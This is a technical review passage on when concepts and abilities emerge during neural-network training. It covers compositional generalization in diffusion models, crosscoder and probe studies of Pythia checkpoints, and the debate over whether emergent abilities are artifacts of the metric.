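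Masking more prompts made the networks take longer to learn. It also changed the triangles from blue through purple to red, because a network often trained on "triangle" without a colour learns that triangles are red. Another toy equation reproduces this, but it too assumes part of the result, because it sets the target for blue to fall from 1 to 0 in proportion to the share of masked prompts.

With half of these prompts masked, exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. These runs were short, so some of the three failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

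Park and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. They trained one network without any images of women with hats. Ordinary prompts for women with hats mostly produced women without hats and did not succeed within 2 million steps, but interventions on the representation began to produce women with hats near step 500,000. In some of the circle experiments, ordinary prompts later succeeded, which showed that the network could draw the picture without help. The CelebA gap is the largest in the study, but it is harder to interpret because it lacks this confirmation.

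The results for smiling women are less clear. According to the paper's main text, the network learned to produce images of them, but according to the appendix, it had not fully done so after 2 million steps.

### Could the intervention supply the ability?

A sufficiently flexible intervention can supply an ability that the network lacks. In an extreme example, *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved that an untrained one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class if it is given a suitable soft prompt. A soft prompt is a series of freely chosen lists of numbers put in front of the input. Here it holds all the knowledge of the function, in effect by storing examples of it, and attention averages the examples' outputs, giving more weight to examples close to the input. For sufficiently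 smooth functions on a two-dimensional surface, halving the squared error takes a prompt about four times as long when the examples are noisy.

Park and colleagues' intervention can add far less information than swapping in a trained embedding module. Choosing among 16 combinations of α and β supplies at most four bits, and the directions for blue and large come from the network's own embedding module. According to *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), transformers whose inner layers stay random can solve four algorithmic tasks perfectly when only their embedding and output layers are trained. So the success of the swap doesn't by itself show that the rest of the generator had learned to combine concepts.

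The timing is better evidence, because the same interventions failed before the turn. Results agreed across five random starts, so a lucky run is unlikely. Picking the best result also seems too weak to explain the high accuracy. For exaggerated prompts, Park and colleagues report the best accuracy from five colour settings, including the ordinary prompt. If each setting had a true success rate of 50% and was tested on 32 pictures, the best of the five would average about 60%, well below the near-perfect accuracy they found.

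These controls do not establish how much of the ability was present at step 6,000. The strongest exaggeration increases the difference between the blue and red numbers in the prompt from 0.2 to 0.9. If a network's response to colour in small circles were growing steadily, such a prompt might work when the response was only about a fifth as strong as an ordinary prompt needs, and the hidden capability would then be only partly learned.

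Park and colleagues have some evidence against this from classifier-free guidance, a common way of making a generator follow its prompt more closely. The generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without + w × (with − without)

The turn stayed sharp at every guidance strength w tested, and guidance helped only after the turn. If the response to colour were merely weak, a larger w should have brought success earlier and smoothed out the turn. But guidance exaggerates the whole prompt, including the size, so this isn't a clean test of the response to colour.

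A successful intervention may also work by a route that the network never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common kinds of intervention produce representations outside the usual range. The paper also constructs a small circuit that separates two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the circuit classify each B input as A. For one of the two B inputs, this works only because it activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. The intervention's success therefore reveals little about how the circuit normally recognises A.

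Park and colleagues' interventions could have the same problem, because α = 4 makes the blue part of the representation five times as large. One could check this by comparing the units active during an early intervention with those active later, when ordinary prompts succeed.

The failures before the turn are also less informative if the search for a working prompt was not thorough. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) recommends optimising the prompt by gradient descent instead of searching by hand. An optimised prompt might produce small blue circles before step 6,000, but given Hsu and Lai's result, it might also produce them in a network that had learned nothing. A fairer test would use the same prompt length and amount of optimisation at every checkpoint, and include an untrained network for comparison.

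### Other generators and more complex scenes

A separate group's research supports part of the account. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models could produce unseen combinations of properties in simple shapes, faces and videos. MaskGIT, which predicts discrete image tokens, mostly struggled to do so. When the researchers changed one part of the design at a time, predicting continuous values instead of discrete tokens produced the largest improvement.

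They also found that how abruptly a model learns to combine concepts depends on the system. A diffusion model improved gradually with a continuous encoding of the images and more abruptly with a discrete one, although both versions ended up combining concepts about equally well.

Incomplete labels did more damage in Farid and colleagues' experiments than in Park and colleagues'. When Farid and colleagues left each property out of the training prompts 10% of the time, the models usually failed on at least some new combinations, even when the test prompt was complete. They scored the images the models produced from these test prompts, so in some of these failures the model could have had a capability that the prompts didn't reveal.

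In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier experiments for using single objects and continuous properties. A training set with many slightly different reds and blues covers the possible combinations more densely than real captions do. The researchers trained diffusion models on scenes that combined two properties with ten values each, such as the colour and number of spheres, and withheld up to 80 of the 100 combinations.

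Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were withheld from training. It fell least for assigning colours to two objects and most for spatial relations. More training data helped but did not remove the problem. With 10,000 training pictures, counting accuracy peaked early and then declined while the training loss continued to fall.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the failure on new combinations reflects a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. But they tested only what the models produced from prompts, so their results don't show whether the models lack the ability to combine the concepts or have an ability that the prompts didn't bring out.

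*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives evidence that some models fail because they lack the necessary structure. Bradley tested whether models could generate scenes with more objects than the training scenes contained. In the models that succeeded, the prediction for each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the prompt. The models that failed lacked this property, and enforcing it made a model that had failed succeed. This intervention changed how the model computes the picture, so the result doesn't suggest that the original model already had the ability.

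### The contrast with grokking

Park and colleagues distinguish their finding from grokking in two ways. Grokking experiments usually test unseen examples of the same kind as the training data, while the small blue circle is a new combination of concepts. Also, the internal algorithm for modular addition forms gradually before accuracy rises, whereas Park and colleagues report that the internal ability to combine concepts appears suddenly.

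The second contrast depends partly on how progress was measured. The gradual progress in modular addition appeared in a continuous loss, whereas Park and colleagues measured how often an intervention produced the right picture. That score could jump when a steadily growing response crosses a threshold. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the weights change continuously throughout the turn. Park and colleagues hypothesise that concept learning is a phase transition, but they did not test whether the change becomes sharper as the network or dataset grows.

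## When concepts appear during language-model pretraining

Park and colleagues chose every concept in their synthetic pictures and could train as many networks as they needed. Language models learn from text that contains more concepts than anyone can list, and training a large one costs too much to repeat often. To study how these models develop, researchers therefore mostly test checkpoints that developers have published.

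### What checkpoints can date

Published checkpoints come from models of realistic size trained on ordinary text, and researchers can apply new measures to them long after training has ended. But they give only coarse timing, even in Pythia, and some other models have no public checkpoints from early training. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) compares Pythia with Apertus, an open language model whose earliest available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this is equivalent to roughly step 105,000 of its 143,000, far later than most of the changes that researchers have dated in Pythia.

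Most studies also have only one run of each model. Pythia models of different sizes are not independent repetitions, because they were all trained on the same text in the same order and share a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises over the first 1,430 steps. If two sizes both change near step 1,000, the cause could be the text, the rising learning rate or something general about how language models learn.

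### Chess concepts and simple statistics

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an early study of this kind, reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This is good evidence that human concepts can form without human examples, but the timing is too imprecise to show whether the concepts formed before the program's play improved.

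Later work found that networks learn in a more definite order, starting with simple statistics of their data. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic, and the way two pixels vary together is a second-order one. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on pictures whose simple statistics belonged to the wrong class. They could, for example, adjust the pixel values in a photograph of a dog to match those typical of goldfish pictures. A person would still clearly see a dog, but between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the classifiers tended to assign such pictures to the class that matched their simple statistics, most often at about step 512. Later in training, the classifiers relied on more complex patterns and stopped making this error.

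Belrose and colleagues proved that, for text, the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences are mathematically equivalent to simple statistics. They gave Pythia models artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text fell at first, then rose as their predictions came to fit real sentences. Late in training it fell again, below its earlier minimum, because the models had learned to use context to adapt to unusual text.

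This order fits the solvable models, which learn strong patterns first. Token frequencies are a strong pattern because they affect every prediction. The order also means a language model's loss can fall a long way before the model has learned any grammar.

### Following a feature through 32 checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder can break a model's representations down into features, but training a separate one on each checkpoint would produce a different list of features each time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on many checkpoints at once.

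The crosscoder takes the representations of the same token at all 32 checkpoints and computes one activation, fᵢ, for each feature i. The activation is shared by the checkpoints, but each checkpoint t has its own direction, dᵢₜ, for the feature. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's representation:

rebuilt representation at checkpoint t = bₜ + Σ fᵢ dᵢₜ

where bₜ is a constant. Suppose that the feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on the word "buildings". If its direction at step 2,000 is (0.6, 0.8), it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the rebuilt representation. If the model had no such feature at step 128, adding anything there would make the reconstruction worse. The training of the crosscoder also penalises every active feature according to fᵢ times the length of dᵢₜ, so it shrinks the direction at step 128 almost to zero. The length of dᵢₜ thus shows how strongly the feature is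 present at each checkpoint.

To check this reading, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect when each feature was active. A probe's loss tended to be lower at checkpoints where the feature's direction vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

They applied the method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Some features, mostly responding to particular tokens, were present in the random initial network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Once formed, they usually lasted. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, compared with 66% for a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never disappeared.

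Before the burst, the models seem to have learned mainly the frequencies of tokens and pairs of tokens. Their predictions quickly came close to those frequencies, and the training loss approached the level achievable from the frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

Ge and colleagues also measured how many dimensions of the representation space the features filled, with overlapping features adding less to the total. Two perpendicular features count as two dimensions, while two equally strong features in the same direction count as one. The total fell and then rose around the time of the burst, and in Pythia-160M it ended at about 70% of the available dimensions. They suggest that the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones.

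The features' directions also turned sharply around step 1,000. A feature's direction before that point was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, which then rotated only gradually. This turn may be a side effect of the features forming, rather than a separate event. A feature that barely existed before step 1,000 had a very short direction vector, so noise could easily determine where it pointed, and random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

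### Complex features and abrupt ones

Ge and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.309, so the time of the peak accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity. One would expect a weak correlation if the strength of a pattern in the data determines when a network learns it, because complex patterns can be more common than simple ones.

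The order is clearer for features that Ge and colleagues identified by fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that respond to repeated sequences, and others that stay active throughout a particular kind of text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be steps 1,250 to 2,500 in Pythia. If Pythia's induction heads formed at a similar point, many of the features that respond to repeated sequences appeared long after them.

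Some features took a long time to reach full strength, while others appeared abruptly. The checkpoints are too far apart to tell how abruptly early features appeared, but late features are easier to judge. The last eight checkpoints are spaced about 13,700 steps apart, so a feature that first appeared between the final two took at most about 11% as many steps to form as had come before it.

However, an abrupt appearance can also be an artifact of the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long stretches of repeated text but were present at different times, each appearing and vanishing abruptly. The model probably had one gradually changing concept, which the crosscoder split into several features. Crosscoders with more features split it further, with the smallest crosscoder using three features for it and the largest using eight. Ge and colleagues report that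 this splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

### Features that a task depends on

A feature's presence doesn't show that the model uses it, so Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to three tasks at every checkpoint. One task was subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase, as in "The teachers near the desk are". They replaced the context with one that called for the other verb form, then multiplied each feature's change in activation by its estimated effect on the model's preference between the two forms.

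In Pythia-160M, the first features to contribute to subject-verb agreement were those for plural nouns and plural subjects. A feature for both compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun contributed later, followed by features that mark where such a phrase ends. These last features make sense because, in "the teachers near the desk are", the model has to detect where "near the desk" ends to match "are" with "teachers".

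Ge and colleagues then removed either the highest-ranked features or all the others. Removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. Results were similar for continuing repeated sequences. The third task was to end a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the answer is Mary. Removing the top features impaired performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so they were only part of what the task required.

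These ablations show which features each checkpoint relied on, so they are much better evidence of use than a feature's strength alone. To show that a model had been failing because it lacked a particular feature, researchers would also need to add that feature to an earlier checkpoint, as others have done with attention patterns.

### Changes after accuracy levels off

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features mattered for subject–verb agreement at each stage of pretraining. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights.

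Bayazit and colleagues define a feature's effect as how much setting it to zero reduces the model's preference for the correct verb. Suppose the correct verb has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2. If removing the feature changes both probabilities to 0.4, the natural logarithm of their ratio falls from 1.10 to 0, so the effect is 1.10. In practice, they approximate this effect with gradients. They then divide the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints, so effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 become shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

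In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. It then stayed level until the end of training at 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing:

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
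| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tend to represent particular words first and grammatical classes later. In OLMo, this trend continued long after accuracy had mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, and new features for categories such as plural nouns for jobs were still appearing by 3 trillion tokens.

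BLOOM's features became less language-specific during pretraining. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that responded only to English, and its shared features mostly dealt with punctuation. Later it had a feature that responded to the word for "boss" in several languages. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, accuracy on agreement changed little, but the overlap between the most important features for different languages grew substantially, especially among languages in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and much of what Hindi shared was punctuation.

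Accuracy near its maximum cannot show whether a model is becoming more confident or more general, so it is unsurprising that the internal changes went unnoticed. The evidence that features became more abstract is weaker than the evidence that they changed. People labelled the features by hand, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective, and some early features had no clear meaning. The shares are also relative, so a share of 0.99 doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The comparison jumps from 4 to 286 billion tokens, so it can't show whether the change was gradual.

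### Concept Energy

Crosscoders find features without a predefined list of concepts. Wang and colleagues instead started from 12 known concepts and asked when the model's loss became sensitive to each. Five were statistics of single tokens and short sequences. The others were parts of speech, three aspects of sentence structure, types of name, and broad meanings of nouns and of verbs.

Their measure, Concept Energy, takes five steps:

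1. Train a linear probe for the concept at one layer of one checkpoint. The weights of the probe give k directions in a representation with d dimensions.
2. For many tokens, calculate the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the representation. The average gradient outer product (AGOP), met earlier in the proofs about plateaus, summarises these gradients.
3. Calculate what share of the gradients' total squared length lies in the concept's directions.
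4. Divide by k/d, the share that random directions would be expected to capture, and take the logarithm to base 2.
5. Do the same for a probe trained on random labels, and subtract the result.

Suppose a representation has four numbers and the gradients for two tokens are (2, 0, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1, 1). Their squared lengths sum to 16. If the concept's direction is the first coordinate, it captures 4 + 4 = 8, or half the total. A random direction would capture a quarter on average, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. If the control direction, from the probe for random labels, is the third coordinate, it captures 2 of the 16. That is half the expected share, so the logarithm is −1. Concept Energy is then 1 − (−1) = 2, which means the loss is four times as sensitive to the concept's direction as to the control's.

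Real values are smaller. In Pythia-410M, from step 64 on, the median for parts of speech was 0.38, meaning 30% more sensitivity than the control. The medians for the other concepts ranged from 0.08 to 1.01.

Concept Energy indicates whether changing the representation of a concept would change the loss. Wang and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the model uses the concept. It also does not show that training is strengthening the concept, because squaring the gradients discards their signs, so two tokens with opposite gradients both add to the score.

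### Does the energy come first?

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy and probe selectivity at 19 checkpoints. For each concept, they compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the interval in which selectivity, averaged over layers, rose fastest. They treated the two events as simultaneous if their times in training differed by less than a factor of √2, which is about half the usual gap between their checkpoints on a log scale.

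The peak came before the fastest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. In the median layer, the peak's step number was about a third of that of the fastest rise. Parts of speech were the exception, with the two events simultaneous in Pythia-410M and the peak slightly later in Pythia-1B.

The result depends a great deal on which moment represents Concept Energy:

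| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half the total area under the curve | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first-peak rule favours an early date for Concept Energy, because it always takes the earliest peak and about 45% of the layer curves had more than one. The date for selectivity, by contrast, comes from the steepest rise anywhere in training. The area rule favours a late date, because Concept Energy often stays above zero for the rest of training, which pushes the halfway point later. Using the highest value is more balanced, and it puts the energy first in 15 of 24 comparisons and last in four. Comparing a peak in energy with a rise in selectivity also biases the result slightly against the hypothesis, since any curve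 must rise before it peaks. On balance, there seems to be a tendency, but not a general rule, for the loss to become sensitive to a concept before probes improve most.

Some of Wang and colleagues' other checks are reassuring. When they used raw probe scores instead of selectivity, the counts barely changed, to 10 of 12 in each model. Two aspects of sentence structure had negative selectivity throughout because the random labels were easier to read than the real ones, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with these two. Without them, the counts are nine of ten concepts in the smaller model and eight of ten in the larger.

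Both dates come from the same probe, so they also trained separate probes on two halves of the data and took one date from each. The order didn't change. But they did this only for parts of speech in Pythia-410M, where the two events were simultaneous anyway, so it is unclear whether the peaks for other concepts would still come early in this test.

For single-token frequency, Concept Energy rose again in many layers late in training, long after probes could first decode the concept. A concept can therefore affect the loss well after the model has learned to represent it.

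### Comparisons with behaviour

For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy first peaked near step 357, at about the time the probe improved fastest. Grammatical accuracy improved fastest much later, near step 1,414. Wang and colleagues also looked at when the models' predictions came closest to the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triplets. For single tokens, this was at step 128 in Pythia-1B and step 256 in Pythia-410M. Concept Energy peaked before the closest match in all six comparisons.

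A model's outputs can also lag behind because of its last layer. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state, h, by a readout matrix that has one row of weights for each token. It prefers "are" to "is" if

h · (row for "are" − row for "is") > 0

Suppose that h = (1, 2) and the difference between the rows is (0.3, −0.2). Their dot product is −0.1, so the model predicts "is". If the difference becomes (0.1, 0.4) later in training, the dot product with the same hidden state is 0.9, and the model predicts "are".

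*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could detect whether a subject was singular or plural from the hidden states of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B before the models' own readouts expressed it. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did not express it then either. In one case, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state made "are" more likely. This resembles Kumar's refit test, in which new output weights revealed features that the network could not yet use.

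He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the readout's weights, instead of on representations, to find when the readout changed. In three Pythia models, it reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, when broad categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals, also became readable from its rows. Grammatical accuracy in Pythia-410M rose fastest in the same period, so the readout may account for part of the delay between steps 357 and 1,414.

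He and colleagues tested the cause by training small models, with 31 million weights, that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between hidden states and outputs sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but changing the readout alone is a much stronger test than comparing when changes occur. The result means that two models could represent agreement at the same step but appear to learn it at different times.

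### How much of a representation is enough

A model might need only a small part of a representation to produce its usual outputs. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested this at eight checkpoints of seven language models. They used four standard methods to split the representations at six layers into many directions, and gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1. They then rebuilt the representations from the weighted directions and put them back into the models.

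They chose the weights to keep as little as possible while preserving either the representation itself, the predictions of a simple readout attached to that layer, or the model's own predictions:

| What the weights preserve | Amount kept | Change in predictions | Error in the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.215 |
| Predictions of a simple readout | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.270 |
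| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.959 |

The change in predictions is the divergence between the new and old predictions, relative to the model's original loss. Replacing every representation with the average one would give an error of 1 in the last column. With 6.6% kept, the rebuilt representations were not much like the originals, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

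The later layers are much more sensitive to some directions in the representation than to others. For a small error in one direction, the change in predictions is roughly half the squared error times the sensitivity in that direction. A squared error of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 changes the predictions by about 0.05, while a squared error of 1 with a sensitivity of 1 changes them by about 0.5. A probe may therefore find a concept in a part of the representation that hardly affects the output.

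The 6.6% and 73.0% figures are only roughly comparable. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for keeping directions in every case, but that penalty may weigh more heavily relative to one kind of error than another. The smaller selection also changed the predictions about twice as much as the larger one did.

Bernas and colleagues can compare how much the fitted selections disturbed the predictions at different stages of training. The disturbance generally grew in the Pythia models and OLMo, but it shrank in one of the EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in missing words. The models differ in data, design and checkpoint schedule, so the cause of this difference is unclear, but the seven models show no sign of a shared timetable. Despite its title, the study doesn't date when concepts become sufficient, because it set no threshold for sufficiency and did not follow individual directions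 from one checkpoint to the next. The directions also may not correspond to concepts that people would recognise.

### Comparing the clocks

The clearest dates from these methods all come from Pythia, though from different sizes of it:

| Change | Model | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to token frequencies | 1B; 410M | 128; 256 |
| Agreement becomes easier to read fastest | 410M | 297 |
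| Concept Energy for agreement first peaks | 410M | 357 |
| Parts of speech become easier to read fastest | 410M | 490 |
| Readout reorganises | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512–1,600 |
| Most new features begin to form | 160M, 6.9B | 1,000 |
| Agreement accuracy rises fastest | 410M | 1,414 |
| Features for repeated sequences appear | 6.9B | 10,000–100,000 |
| More abstract features take over in agreement | 1B | After 2,000 |

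Probes improved fastest on agreement and parts of speech before most new features had begun to form. One explanation is that a probe can combine many weak signals, including features from the initial network that respond to particular tokens. For agreement, the last token before the verb is already a good clue. A crosscoder favours patterns that are strong and active only some of the time, so it may miss a concept that is still spread thinly across the representation. The feature dates also come from a single middle layer, while the probe dates are averages over all layers.

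Several of the changes fall between steps 512 and 2,000, where Pythia has only one saved checkpoint, at step 1,000. One checkpoint is too few to tell whether the features, the readout and the outputs changed together or one after another. The learning rate was also still rising for much of this period, which could have made several changes happen earlier or closer together. Saving more checkpoints between these steps, and repeating the training with different warm-up periods and text orderings, would help separate these possibilities.

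## Whether a jump lies in the network or in the metric

When a score jumps, the network may have changed abruptly, or the score may have made a gradual change look abrupt. An average score can also hide abrupt changes, improving smoothly while individual skills jump.

### Training time and model size

Most of the jumps described so far happened during the training of a single network. The best-known dispute about sudden abilities concerns jumps between finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

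A sudden jump in score as network size increases doesn't imply a sudden jump during training, or the reverse. The points on a curve of score against size come from separate networks, each with its own random start. Every network above a certain size might learn a skill gradually, while smaller networks never learn it. Or every network might learn the skill abruptly during training, with the larger ones ending up only slightly better.

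Three-digit addition is a typical example of a jump in accuracy between smaller and larger models. According to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Ganguli and colleagues reported accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently, the score is

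exact match = p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more to the exact-match score than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the increase is less than a quarter as large. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong and therefore appearing to have no ability.

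The same formula makes the addition results look less surprising. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last gain is large, but the third model is more than 13 times the size of the second. Per-digit accuracy would have risen by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 13 points per doubling between the last two.

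Real errors are not independent, and this can change the exact-match score a lot. If a model gets every token right in 90% of ten-token answers and every token wrong in the rest, its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 0.9. If its errors were independent, the same per-token accuracy would give an exact-match score of about 0.35.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways:

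- They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.
- They examined published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. For the model family LaMDA, jumps on the multiple-choice score disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.
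- They created jumps in image models. In one family of networks trained to reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly with size. Counting only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff produced a sudden new "ability".

These tests show that a score can create a jump, and probably did in the arithmetic tasks. They don't show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

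Berti and colleagues raise several objections. Counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one small error. The plot that shows smooth improvement in exact match uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The LaMDA test covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no jump. With only four GPT-3 models, it is hard to tell a smooth curve from a jump between the two largest.

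BLEU, a score for translations, gives partial credit for matching runs of words, but it also has thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words. This weakens another objection to the metric explanation, in which Berti and colleagues point to sharp improvements in French–English translation under BLEU.

### Thresholds that survive continuous scores

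Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2.

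Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that always gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). A model that gives 70% to an option chosen at random and 10% to each of the others scores 1.02 on average. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses, so a smooth curve under a continuous score doesn't prove that learning was gradual.

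This result rules out pass–fail scoring as the cause of the flat stretch on the exam questions, but not on the word problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. It also doesn't establish a jump. In the original paper, the scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt. The climb would look even more gradual if plotted against training steps, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last.

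In the same experiments, models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size or training time. So the size at which an ability appears may simply be the size at which training brings the loss below the threshold. Du and colleagues caution that loss values depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 has no general significance. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities after a change in the data.

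*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a study of how models memorise facts, provides better evidence for sharp changes in a continuous score. It trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Accuracy on the biographical facts stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to above 60%. A similar threshold appeared when the share of biographies in the mixture increased, including in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. According to Berti and colleagues, both thresholds also appear in the validation loss, and below the critical share the models memorised almost nothing even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

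The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose each extra unit of capacity used for web text reduces the loss less than the one before, while each unit used for biographies reduces it by the same amount, in proportion to their share of the data. A small model then achieves the lowest loss by using all its capacity for web text. Once an extra unit would reduce the loss more if used for biographies, all further capacity should go to them.

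These experiments rule out pass–fail scoring and too little exposure as causes of the threshold. But they compare different model sizes and data mixtures, so they don't show whether a model above the threshold learns the biographies suddenly during training. Saxe and colleagues describe a similar kind of threshold in their coherence score, below which a network never learns a category.

### Runs that split into two groups

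Most curves of score against size use one training run per model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that relying on single runs can create jumps under any metric. On some tasks, networks of the same size split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. The split depends only on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance aspects of training.

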